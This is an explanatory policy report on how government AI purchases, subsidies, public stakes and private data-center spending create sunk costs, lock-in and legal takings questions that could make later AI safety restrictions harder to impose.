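# How earlier public commitments and sunk investment make later AI safety restrictions harder

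## What has been promised and spent on AI, and which restrictions would disturb it?

Since about 2025, governments and technology companies have made large, long-term plans on the assumption that AI development will continue. Governments buy AI systems for their own staff, give data centers tax breaks and public land, take shares in chip makers, and publish strategies that promise national leadership in AI. Companies sign leases of up to 30 years and order equipment well ahead of demand. If a government later decides that some AI systems are too dangerous to train or release, it will be changing its policy after others have relied on it. Some of them could sue for compensation, and others could lobby or point out that public offices no longer run well without those systems. The resistance the government meets will depend on who promised what, how much of the money has been spent, and which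 restriction it chooses.

### Terms

A commitment is a contract, subsidy, tax agreement, purchase, public stake or published strategy by which a government leads others to expect continued AI development. In September 2026, for example, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other US agencies, signed a 27-month agreement with OpenAI. It gives agencies discounted access to the company's ChatGPT models, according to Jamison (2026), in *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access*. Companies also have obligations to one another, through leases and chip orders. These matter a great deal to the politics of restriction, but they are not government promises.

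A sunk cost is money that has been spent and cannot be recovered. A developer that has poured the foundations of a data center cannot recover the cost of the concrete by canceling the building. The cost of servers is only partly sunk, because the developer can resell them, probably at a loss.

A reliance interest is the stake of someone who spent money or changed plans because they expected a rule or promise to last. Suppose the US Department of Energy offers a site for data centers, and a power company borrows money to build a gas plant next door. The company then has a reliance interest in the offer, whether or not any court would protect it.

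Lock-in occurs when past choices make changing course much harder than it was at the start. The Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, is a small example. Jamison (2026) reported in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that more than 70 percent of its staff already use large language models. Taking the models away now would interrupt daily work, while refusing to buy them in the first place would not have. The agency keeps access to four AI tools, so it depends less on any one supplier than on language models in general. The Pentagon has had to deal with dependence on a single supplier, Anthropic. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it planned to finish moving its classified work to other companies' models that autumn.

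A safety restriction is a later rule that limits the training, release, use or hardware of AI systems in order to reduce the risk of harm. An example would be a rule that no developer may release a new model until a public agency has tested it. Because the definition depends on purpose, a town that refuses a data center over its water use has not imposed a safety restriction, even though the developer loses the same money.

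### Five kinds of commitment and spending

Government purchases are the simplest kind of commitment. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for prototype AI tools. Drawing on more than 400 pages of contract records, Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported that these prototypes became the basis of the tools now running on the department's classified networks. The contracts are worth up to $800 million in total, but these ceilings don't commit the department to spending that much. The civilian agreements bind the government even more loosely. OpenAI's new GSA deal replaced a flat fee with a charge based on usage (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). An agency that pays by use can stop paying when it stops using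 the product, so the price gives it little reason to continue, though its staff's habits may give it more. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* also found significant growth in federal AI contracts.

Subsidies, tax exemptions and public land make up a second and larger group. Chen, in *The Big AI State*, a critical policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, lists the American measures:

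- An executive order of July 2025 told the Commerce Department to support qualifying data center projects with loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy a project's output for a set period.
- The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for data centers, among them Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory.
- Congress restored a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment from taxable income at once.
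- The government exempted computer equipment from tariffs, at an estimated cost to the federal budget of $19 billion in 2025.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the build-out, also cites a $1 billion federally backed loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and power Microsoft's data centers. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in manufacturing incentives for chip plants. In February 2025, the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI, partly for very large computing centers. That total includes private money, so the public commitment is much smaller.

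Some of these forms of help bind a government more firmly than others. A signed loan guarantee is a contract with a lender, whereas a government can end a tariff exemption by changing the tariff.

Governments have also taken a direct financial interest in the industry. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. That month the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chip sales to China, in return for export licenses. Limiting those exports would therefore reduce the government's own income.

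National strategies and international deals are the vaguest commitments and the hardest to price. The US published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and at the launch President Trump promised to "use every tool at our disposal" to build the world's most powerful AI infrastructure. In January 2025 the British government adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aims to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and it gave the plan £2 billion in that year's spending review. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data center cluster in Abu Dhabi. Chen notes that OpenAI announced the project less than a week after the Trump administration agreed to give the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia access to leading American chips.

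A strategy paper does not by itself oblige anyone to pay anything, but companies can cite it when policy changes. International deals can constrain governments more. The US government runs a program to export American AI systems, backed by public loans and insurance, and the executive order behind it lets officials make exports conditional on the receiving country having "pro‑innovation" regulation. A country that joins on those terms may be accepting a limit on its later restrictions in exchange for chips and finance.

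Private spending is by far the largest item. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by the end of October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count summarized in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion and Meta for over $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders. The total is rough because it mixes short-term orders with leases that run for decades, each company reports differently, and some of the money is not for data centers.

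The companies have not spent most of this money. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) put the smaller amount already spent at over $1 trillion in July 2026, with another $745 billion expected in 2026. Only money already spent can be a sunk cost. A company can sometimes cancel, renegotiate or resell what it has only ordered, although it may owe a penalty.

Promised spending can far exceed actual spending, as it does at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported in November that the company had disclosed about $895.4 billion of committed spending in its stock market listing papers, most of it for computing and infrastructure. Yet it had spent very little of its investors' money. According to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it had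 raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The rest of the committed money has to come from future sales or new investors. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, though Anthropic is counting on much faster growth.

Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had pledged at least $475 billion to cloud providers and must pay much of it even if customers make little use of its models. Many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A safety restriction that reduced sales would therefore lower the company's income at once but leave most of its bills in place. That gives Anthropic, and any developer in its position, a strong reason to oppose restrictions that delay or shrink revenue, even if no government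 has promised it anything.

Adding Anthropic's $895 billion to the $3 trillion would probably count some data centers twice, because Anthropic has pledged money to Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which spend on the buildings and chips that serve Anthropic. It is also unclear how much private spending is a response to government promises. Chen argues that data centers had no shortage of private capital, and that federal policy serves mainly to make returns more certain. If so, companies would have made much of this investment anyway. Investors who would have built without the subsidy have a weaker claim that they relied on it, though they have just as much money at stake.

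### The restrictions that could collide with them

Governments have several ways to restrict AI for safety reasons, and they differ a lot in what they would disturb.

A training limit caps the computing power a developer may use to build a model, or forbids some kinds of training. Such a limit would affect the larger part of Anthropic's computing bill. According to Kahn's figures, the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. Much of the hardware left idle by the limit could probably serve customers instead, but only if there were enough demand.

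Under pre-release approval, a developer must get permission from a public body before it offers a new model. A mandatory waiting period is a fixed delay before release, or before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. Companies can plan around a waiting period because they know its length in advance. Approval is harder to plan for because the public body may refuse it.

A government can also order a company to withdraw a model that people already use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. During the standoff, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on AI companies should have expected government intervention. Zhou (2026) pointed out in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warns investors in its listing papers that future rules could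 limit where it deploys its models and shrink its market. Such warnings weaken any later claim that a restriction came as a surprise.

Disclosure duties require developers to publish or report information, such as their safety tests or the data they trained on. The EU's AI Act already imposes some on developers of general-purpose models. Complying takes staff time and may expose trade secrets, but developers can keep running their data centers.

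Chip export limits restrict where companies may sell advanced processors. The US has applied them to China since 2022. Extending them to a partner country would conflict directly with deals such as Stargate UAE, whose value depends on a supply of American chips.

A data center moratorium temporarily stops the approval or construction of new sites. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have announced a bill that would stop new construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, and over two hundred environmental groups have called for a national moratorium, according to the AI Now Institute. Their concerns about electricity bills and water are as prominent as those about the dangers of AI itself. The cost would depend heavily on whether a moratorium spared projects already under construction. A ban on new approvals alone would leave existing sites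 untouched and might raise their value by making capacity scarce.

| Restriction | Commitments and spending it would disturb most | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Private spending on research computing | Developers must find another use for chips they own or rent |
| Pre-release approval | Private spending; government purchases | Developers earn nothing from a finished model during review, and agencies get it later or never |
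| Mandatory waiting period | Private spending | Leases and cloud bills continue through a delay of known length |
| Withdrawal of a released model | Government purchases; private spending | Users must switch systems quickly, and the developer loses sales |
| Disclosure duty | Few | Developers carry compliance costs and may lose trade secrets |
| Chip export limit | International deals; revenue shares | Foreign partners cannot equip their data centers, and the government loses income |
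| Data center moratorium | Subsidies, tax breaks and public land; private leases that have not started | Developers cannot use sites and incentives on which they had planned |

Existing commitments can create legal, financial, operational and political obstacles to these restrictions. A company or investor may argue that a constitution, statute, contract or treaty entitles it to compensation or to a slower change of rules. Even where no court would order a government to pay, the prospect of stranded assets, which lose their value before their owners have earned back the cost, can deter it because owners, lenders and taxpayers would share the losses. Public agencies and companies become more dependent on AI as they build their daily work around systems that they cannot quickly replace. Companies, workers and regions that gain from the build-out press governments not to restrict it, and a government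 may itself be reluctant to damage an industry in which it holds shares and on which it has staked its national strategy.

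## Why would money already spent affect a later decision, and how much is exposed?

In practice, past spending affects government decisions about whether to restrict an AI system, although in economics textbooks only future costs and benefits should count. By the textbook rule, a government would compare the harm it expects a restriction to prevent with the benefits that users would lose, and ignore the trillion dollars or so that companies have already spent. These sunk costs affect decisions partly because people reason badly, but also because the money paid for equipment that still earns income for its owner, and other people have arranged their work and investments around that equipment.

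### What an owner loses

Suppose a data center site cost $50 billion to build and equip, brings in $16 billion a year, and costs $4 billion a year to run. Its $12 billion annual margin adds up to $60 billion over five years. That repays the outlay with a modest return, and the buildings still have years of use left.

Now suppose a safety restriction cuts revenue to $10 billion a year and the margin to $6 billion. The owner will keep the site open, because closing it would give up $6 billion a year and recover none of the $50 billion (ignoring the chips' resale value). But five years of the smaller margin come to only $30 billion, so the owner loses money on the site and would not have built it had it foreseen the restriction. The owner is not committing the sunk cost fallacy, because it is considering only future income, which the restriction has cut by $6 billion a year.

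Economists call this kind of income a quasi-rent, meaning whatever an existing asset earns above the cost of keeping it running. Quasi-rents make an owner easier to regulate in one respect. A company that has not yet built can threaten to go elsewhere, but a finished site can't move, and it will stay open under rules that would have stopped anyone from building it. But its owner also has a strong reason to fight the restriction, since lobbying that was certain to defeat it would be worth almost $6 billion a year. If investors expect governments to tighten the rules once the money is spent, they will ask for a higher return or a binding promise before they build.

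A data center's computing power remains usable even if its owner loses money. If lenders seize the data center and sell it for $20 billion, the buyer can make a good return on a margin of $6 billion a year. A financial crash could therefore ruin many investors and still leave almost as much AI running as before.

The loss also depends on what else the site could be used for. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* describes large data centers as so specialized that owners would struggle to sell or lease them for other purposes. The grid connection may be worth more than the building, since solar farms, wind farms and batteries now use the connections of some former coal plants. Electricity customers can also lose money if a utility upgrades the grid for a site that then sits idle. In June 2025, Ohio approved a partial remedy that requires large data centers to pay for most of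 the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, and to pay a fee if they leave early.

### Why later choices follow earlier ones

Changing course can become harder even when no single owner has much to lose. The political scientist Paul Pierson explained how in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), building on work by the economist Brian Arthur. A process has increasing returns when each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive. Pierson uses the example of an urn with one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually stabilizes, but it could stabilize at almost any value, and the first few draws largely determine which.

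Technologies behave somewhat like the urn for several reasons. Once a company has paid the high cost of building a plant, serving one more customer is cheap. Engineers get better with practice at the chips and software they already use. People benefit from using what others use. They also invest in whatever they expect to win, which helps it win. Pierson thought politics was even more prone to this than markets, because legislatures deliberately make many rules hard to repeal and because groups that gain power early can use it to change the rules in their favor.

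Counting the money and effort needed to leave an established path differs from honoring a sunk cost, because they have not been spent yet. Under the textbook rule, a government should include them in its decision. If replacing AI tools in a public agency would cost $200 million next year, the government should count that amount but ignore the $200 million the agency already spent installing them.

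Gregory Unruh applied similar reasoning to fossil fuels in 2000 and called the result carbon lock-in. In *Power Couple?*, Gui and Dai (2026) summarize his argument that carbon-intensive technologies depend on a web of infrastructure, regulation, skills and sunk investment that resists change as a whole. Gasoline cars, for example, came with filling stations, trained mechanics and fuel taxes that pay for roads. A government that wants to replace gasoline engines has to deal with all of these.

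The AI build-out is adding to this older lock-in. Gui and Dai cite reports that utilities facing sudden demand from data centers have run coal and gas plants harder, delayed planned closures and ordered new gas plants. The owners of those plants have their own reason to want the data centers to stay open.

Lock-in is easy to overstate, however. Gui and Dai ask why energy transitions happen at all if lock-in is so strong. In their model, AI developers keep relying on fossil power when the market value of better AI grows at least as fast as the energy it needs, but investment in renewables can displace fossil power when energy needs grow faster. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists lock-in as one of several social mechanisms that will shape AI. Another is organized opposition, which he thinks scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe tend to leave out. Such opposition recently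 won a moratorium on new data centers in New York. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, draws on Pierson to warn that governments may respond too slowly to steer AI before its course becomes hard to reverse. But his framework is conceptual and he does not test it on data, so it doesn't measure how locked in AI already is.

### Do people throw good money after bad?

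When the US Congress reviewed funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, in 1981, Senator Denton argued that stopping after spending $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote him as an example of the sunk cost fallacy. They also quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to exploit it. He planned to start building new plants before opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the licenses, the companies would have built so much that "no one in their right mind will stop us". An AI developer that expected a safety law could hurry its construction for the same reason.

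To test whether people reason this way, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90 percent complete when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the rest of the money to finish the plane. Another 60 students read about the same rival, but their company had spent nothing so far and could use its last $1 million of research money to develop a plane invisible to radar. Only 10 of them would have spent it.

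In a field experiment, researchers randomly gave some buyers of a $15 theater season ticket a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season. In another test, students had to choose between a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more. About a third chose the $100 trip, and economics students who had just studied sunk costs did so as often as the others.

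The psychologist Barry Staw studied a related tendency in 1976 that he called escalation of commitment. His participants played an executive who gave $10 million of research money to one of two divisions of a company. They then learned how that division had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that participants gave the division they had chosen 64.8 percent of the new money if it had done badly, and 46.0 percent if it had done well. The tendency was weaker when someone else had made the first decision. If officials behave like this, the ministers who championed an AI program would be the slowest to cut it after bad news.

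Later studies give Staw's finding much weaker support. Armstrong and colleagues ran seven versions of the experiment with 365 business students, using decisions about advertising and product design. In five of them, people put slightly less into the failing choice than into the successful one, and in the other two the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also found that Staw's participants did not know enough to work out which division deserved the money, so neither choice was clearly a mistake. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used Staw's scenario with 365 Polish speakers, who gave more to successful projects, and it did not matter who had made the first decision. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found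 partial support for Staw.

In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) found the usual sunk-cost effect when people answered hypothetical questions, but the opposite when they invested real money. Those who had put in more at the start were less likely to continue.

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) provides the best evidence from companies. In some mergers, the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between the signing of the deal and its completion, the buyer ends up paying more for the same business, regardless of its quality. Guenzel compared deals in which the market had raised the cost with deals in which it had not. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of cost cut the rate at which companies later sold the business by 8 to 9 percent. So sunk costs do seem to influence large firms with professional managers, but the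 effect is modest. None of these studies tested regulators. It seems reasonable to expect that past spending will make officials somewhat more reluctant to restrict AI, and that audiences will respond well to speeches saying "we can't waste all this." Quasi-rents and switching costs are probably larger obstacles, and they would remain even if officials ignored sunk costs.

### The value of being able to stop

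Investment can also affect later decisions by removing choices that would have been useful. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If people build on a wilderness, they can't restore it, even if they later learn that it was worth more than they thought. A planner should therefore require more than a positive expected return before allowing construction, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

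A hypothetical AI case shows how large the effect can be. A government can allow a new kind of AI system now or wait a year. The system would bring $4 billion of benefits in the first year, after which tests will show whether it is safe. There is a 70 percent chance that it is safe, in which case it will bring another $20 billion. If it is unsafe and stays in use, it will do $40 billion of harm.

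| Choice | Calculation ($ billion) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, and stop at no cost if the tests go badly | 4 + 0.7 × 20 | $18 billion |
| Wait for the tests, then decide | 0.7 × 20 | $14 billion |
| Start now, with no way to stop | 4 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 | $6 billion |

Starting with no way to stop is still better than never starting, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test, but it is much worse than waiting. The government should start now if stopping would cost less than about $13 billion, and otherwise wait. Each long contract, subsidy or new dependence raises that cost a little, and together they can push it past the threshold without anyone having decided to give up the ability to stop.

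Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same logic to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can wait should build only if the expected return exceeds the cost by enough to justify giving up the chance to wait. Uncertainty about future safety rules should therefore slow irreversible investment somewhat, even before any rule exists. By the same reasoning, the owner of a running plant may keep it open through a period of losses, because closing would give up the chance to profit if conditions improve and reopening might be expensive.

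The argument does not always support restriction. In the example, waiting costs $4 billion. A shutdown can also be hard to reverse if research staff leave or the site loses a power connection that takes years to get back. A temporary halt that keeps the site staffed and connected preserves both options, but someone has to pay for the idle time.

### Three different sums

Arguments about the cost of restricting AI tend to mix up three amounts: the money spent, the part of it that the owner has not yet recovered, and the future benefit that society would lose. These amounts can differ widely. Suppose that chips account for $35 billion of the cost of the $50 billion site, and buildings and power equipment for the other $15 billion. The owner writes off, or depreciates, these assets by counting part of their purchase price as an expense each year as they age. Spread evenly, that is $7 billion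 a year over five years for the chips and $0.75 billion a year over 20 years for the rest. The part of the purchase price not yet written off is the book value.

| End of year | Chips ($ billion) | Buildings and power ($ billion) | Unrecovered total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| 1 | 28 | 14.25 | 42.25 |
| 2 | 21 | 13.5 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 12.75 | 26.75 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
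| 5 | 0 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

The total spent stays at $50 billion, a figure that sounds impressive in a debate but doesn't help with a decision. The unrecovered amount falls to $34.5 billion after two years and $19 billion after four. That amount is only a rough guide to what a permanent ban would cost the owner, because the owner could resell some of the chips and a very profitable site is worth more than its book value.

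The loss to society is different from the owner's loss. Suppose customers would be willing to pay $20 billion a year for the site's services but are charged only $16 billion. With running costs of $4 billion, closing the site for a year loses $16 billion of benefit, minus any harm the closure prevents. If those customers could get most of what they need from an older and safer model, the loss might be only a few billion. The $16 billion already includes the owner's lost margin of $12 billion, so adding the two would count the margin twice. If the expected harm is greater than the lost benefit, the restriction is worthwhile regardless of the owner's finances, although who should bear the loss is a separate question.

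A pause costs far less than a ban. If the chips sat idle for 90 days, the upper end of a waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, they would lose a quarter of a year of useful life, worth about $1.75 billion. The buildings would lose about another $0.2 billion. But a rule that delayed only new models would let the chips serve existing ones. If that work were worth 80 percent as much as the work it replaced, the loss on the chips would be about $0.35 billion.

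### Why the exposed total keeps growing

Each site becomes less exposed as it ages, but total exposure grows while companies spend more each year, because the new equipment adds more unrecovered value than the old equipment loses. A government that waits to impose restrictions would therefore face less exposure if companies had stopped building, but it faces more while their spending keeps growing.

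A formula makes the point exact. Let I be current yearly spending on chips, growing at a continuous rate g, and let each chip lose its value evenly over a life of L years. Spending *a* years ago ran at I × e^(−ga), and the owners have not yet recovered a share 1 − a/L of it. Adding up all ages from zero to L gives the total unrecovered value K:

K = I × [1/g − (1 − e^(−gL)) / (g²L)]

With g = 0.4, spending rises by about 49 percent a year. With a chip life of five years, K is 1.42 times current yearly spending. Because K is a fixed multiple of spending, it grows at the same rate, and a government that waits two years will face more than twice the exposure.

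If spending levels off, the total, K, still rises from 1.42 to 2.5 times yearly spending over the next five years, because full-sized purchases replace the older, smaller ones. Only a cut in spending brings K down quickly. If companies stopped buying chips, K would fall by more than half within two years.

Buildings and power equipment last longer, so they make up a larger share of the exposed sum than of the spending. With a life of 20 years and the same growth rate, their multiple is about 2.19. If the industry splits its money as the example site does, with 70 percent going to chips, the overall multiple is about 1.65. The $745 billion that Morales gave as expected spending for 2026 would then imply about $1.2 trillion of unrecovered value. This figure is more an illustration than an estimate, because growth has not been so steady and the real split differs between companies.

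### How long do AI chips keep their value?

All these figures depend on how long a chip lasts, and investors disagree about that. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) explains that assuming a longer life raises reported profits. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to its owner's reported expenses if it is assumed to last four years, but only $5,000 a year if it is assumed to last eight. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

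The evidence on physical survival favors Nadella. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that the companies assume a six-year life in their accounts and pessimists say three, but Google's cloud service kept one type of AI chip running until nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's kept another for eight. Breakdowns are also rare. At one American research cluster with more than a thousand Nvidia chips, technicians had to replace less than 1 percent of them a year. Critics often cite a failure rate of 9 percent a year from a long training run at Meta, but Meta was counting interruptions to the job, most of which a restart fixes.

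A chip can still work but earn little. Rajgopal argues that the continued use of old chips doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment is profitable. Zeoli thinks chips earn most of their money early, which no large cloud company's depreciation schedule reflects. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, finds the assumed lives reasonable but objects to the accounting rules, partly because a company that changes its estimate applies the change only to future years. On the example site, suppose the owner decides after two years that its chips will last six years instead of five. It now spreads the remaining $21 billion over four years instead of three, so at the end of year 4 the books show $10.5 billion of unrecovered chip value instead of $7 billion, even though the chips themselves haven't changed. Book value is therefore an unreliable measure of what a restriction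 would destroy, especially if owners expect compensation for the loss.

The dispute over how long chips last matters for safety policy. If chips have shorter lives, a permanent ban would strand less value, but a short pause would waste more.

| Assumed chip life | Chip value unrecovered after year 2 | Chip value lost in an idle quarter | Industry's unrecovered chip value, as a multiple of yearly chip spending (g = 0.4) |
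|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $11.7 billion | $2.9 billion | 1.04 |
| 5 years | $21 billion | $1.75 billion | 1.42 |
| 6 years | $23.3 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.55 |
| 8 years | $26.3 billion | $1.1 billion | 1.75 |

If Burry is right, developers have more reason to complain about a 90-day wait and less reason to complain about a ban in three years. Timing matters even more given Zeoli's point about early earnings. Suppose the chips on the example site lose five fifteenths of their value in the first year, four fifteenths in the second, and so on down to one fifteenth in the fifth. An idle quarter would then cost about $2.9 billion in the first year and $0.6 billion in the fifth.

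## When must a US government pay owners for restricting AI?

A US government can usually restrict AI without paying the companies that lose money as a result. The main exception comes from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars governments from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". The clause binds states, counties and cities as well as Congress. It applies when a government seizes a farm to build a road. Since *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922), it has also applied to some rules that leave owners in possession of their property but burden it too heavily, which lawyers call regulatory takings.

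A government that loses such a case owes the market value of what it took, on the day it took it. That can be far less than the owner spent. If a developer paid $1 billion to train a model that rivals have since overtaken, it could recover only what a buyer would have paid for the model when the government took it. Courts also exclude most knock-on losses, such as the owner's lost future business profits.

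### What counts as property

Land, buildings and computer chips are property. So are many contract rights, although a company usually sues for breach instead when the government breaks a contract with it. The chance to sell something in the future is not property by itself. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the government had revoked an importer's permits to bring in semiautomatic rifles because it wanted to keep such weapons out of the country. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most takings cases against the federal government, ruled that the importer had no property right to sell the rifles in the American market because those sales had always depended on the government's permission.

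It is less clear whether an AI model counts as property. Its most valuable part is its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that weights lack the human author that copyright requires, and that patents cover only certain inventions. Developers therefore rely on trade secret law, which protects valuable information for as long as its owner keeps it secret. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause, so weights probably qualify. The owner permanently loses that right if anyone publishes the weights.

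### When payment is automatic

The government must pay if it physically takes over property, however good its reasons. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York had taken property by requiring a landlord to allow cable television equipment on her roof. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it applied the same rule to raisins that farmers had to hand over to a federal program. If the government confiscated an AI developer's chips, or copied the company's model weights for its own use, it would almost certainly owe compensation.

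A safety law might also let public testers into AI laboratories. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court ruled that California had taken property by giving union organizers a right to enter farms. That reasoning could apply to AI testers too, but the Court made exceptions for ordinary health and safety inspections and for access that a government requires in return for a license.

A government also automatically owes payment when its rule removes all economic use of land. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state barred him from building any house on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court said that a state must pay for a total loss unless older principles of property law, such as the law of nuisance, already forbade the use. Few owners can meet this test, since even a 95 percent loss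 in a lot's value does not qualify.

The *Lucas* rule may not apply to AI models or chips at all. The opinion treats movable goods differently from land, because governments have always controlled commerce closely and an owner of goods should know that a new rule might make them "economically worthless". Courts still disagree about how broadly that remark applies.

### The Penn Central test

Most disputes fall outside these automatic rules, and courts decide them under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The company owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to put an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it, but the city's landmarks commission refused. The Supreme Court found no taking, partly because the company could go on using the terminal as it always had. It told judges to consider:

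- **Economic impact**: how much value the owner lost.
- **Investment-backed expectations**: what the owner could reasonably expect to do with the property when investing in it.
- **The character of the government's action**: whether it resembles a seizure or a general rule that spreads burdens and benefits across many people. Musser calls the meaning of this factor "often mysterious".

The Court gave these factors no fixed weights, so lawyers find it hard to predict the result of a close case. They can also dispute the size of the loss. Suppose regulators ban a model worth $8 billion, and its developer has other assets worth $72 billion. The developer has lost 100 percent of the model but only 10 percent of the business. In *Penn Central*, the Court refused to treat the airspace above the terminal as a separate property that the owner had lost entirely. It has never said how to divide up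 a company that owns ten models and leases forty data centers.

### How much loss owners have had to bear

Owners have suffered very large losses without compensation. Peter Mugler legally built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, and a few years later the state banned alcohol. The brewery had been worth $10,000 but was now worth at most $2,500 for any other use. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court ruled that the state owed him nothing for stopping a use that its legislature considered harmful to the public. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), it let Los Angeles close a working brickyard in a district that had become residential, although the owner said this would cut the land's value by 92.5 percent, from $800,000 to $60,000. Both cases predate the *Penn Central* test, but judges still cite them.

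A government can even ban all sales of something people already own, without paying them. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), federal rules barred traders from selling Native American artifacts that contained eagle feathers, including ones they had acquired before the law existed. The Supreme Court found no taking because the traders could still keep the artifacts, give them away or charge people to see them. It called the loss of future profits a "slender reed" for a takings claim.

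Governments are also less likely to owe payment if a restriction is temporary. A regional agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a land-use plan. The owners argued that *Lucas* required payment because they had lost all use of their land during that time. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court rejected this argument 6–3 because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. Courts must instead judge a temporary ban under *Penn Central*. The majority said, however, that moratoriums longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism". A 90-day wait before the release of a new AI model would be well below that threshold.

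The law is less settled when a government makes people get rid of something that was legal when they bought it. In December 2018, a federal agency decided that bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, counted as machine guns under an existing law. Owners had to destroy them or hand them in. The Federal Circuit rejected their claims for compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), reasoning that they had never had a right to keep something the agency could validly classify as a machine gun. Three years later, in *Garland v. Cargill*, the Supreme Court ruled that bump stocks are not machine guns, which removed much of the basis for that reasoning. In 2020, a different appeals court had upheld Maryland's ban by a 2–1 vote, on the broader ground that the state had not taken the devices for itself.

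### Secrets, and promises to keep them

Owners have won some of their rare victories in trade secret cases. Monsanto had sent test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when it assessed other companies' products. The Supreme Court's ruling depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, Congress promised applicants that the EPA would keep their trade secrets confidential. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that promise, so the EPA would be taking the company's property if it broke the promise. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for data it submitted before 1972, when Congress had made no such promise, or from 1978, when Congress told applicants how the agency might use their data.

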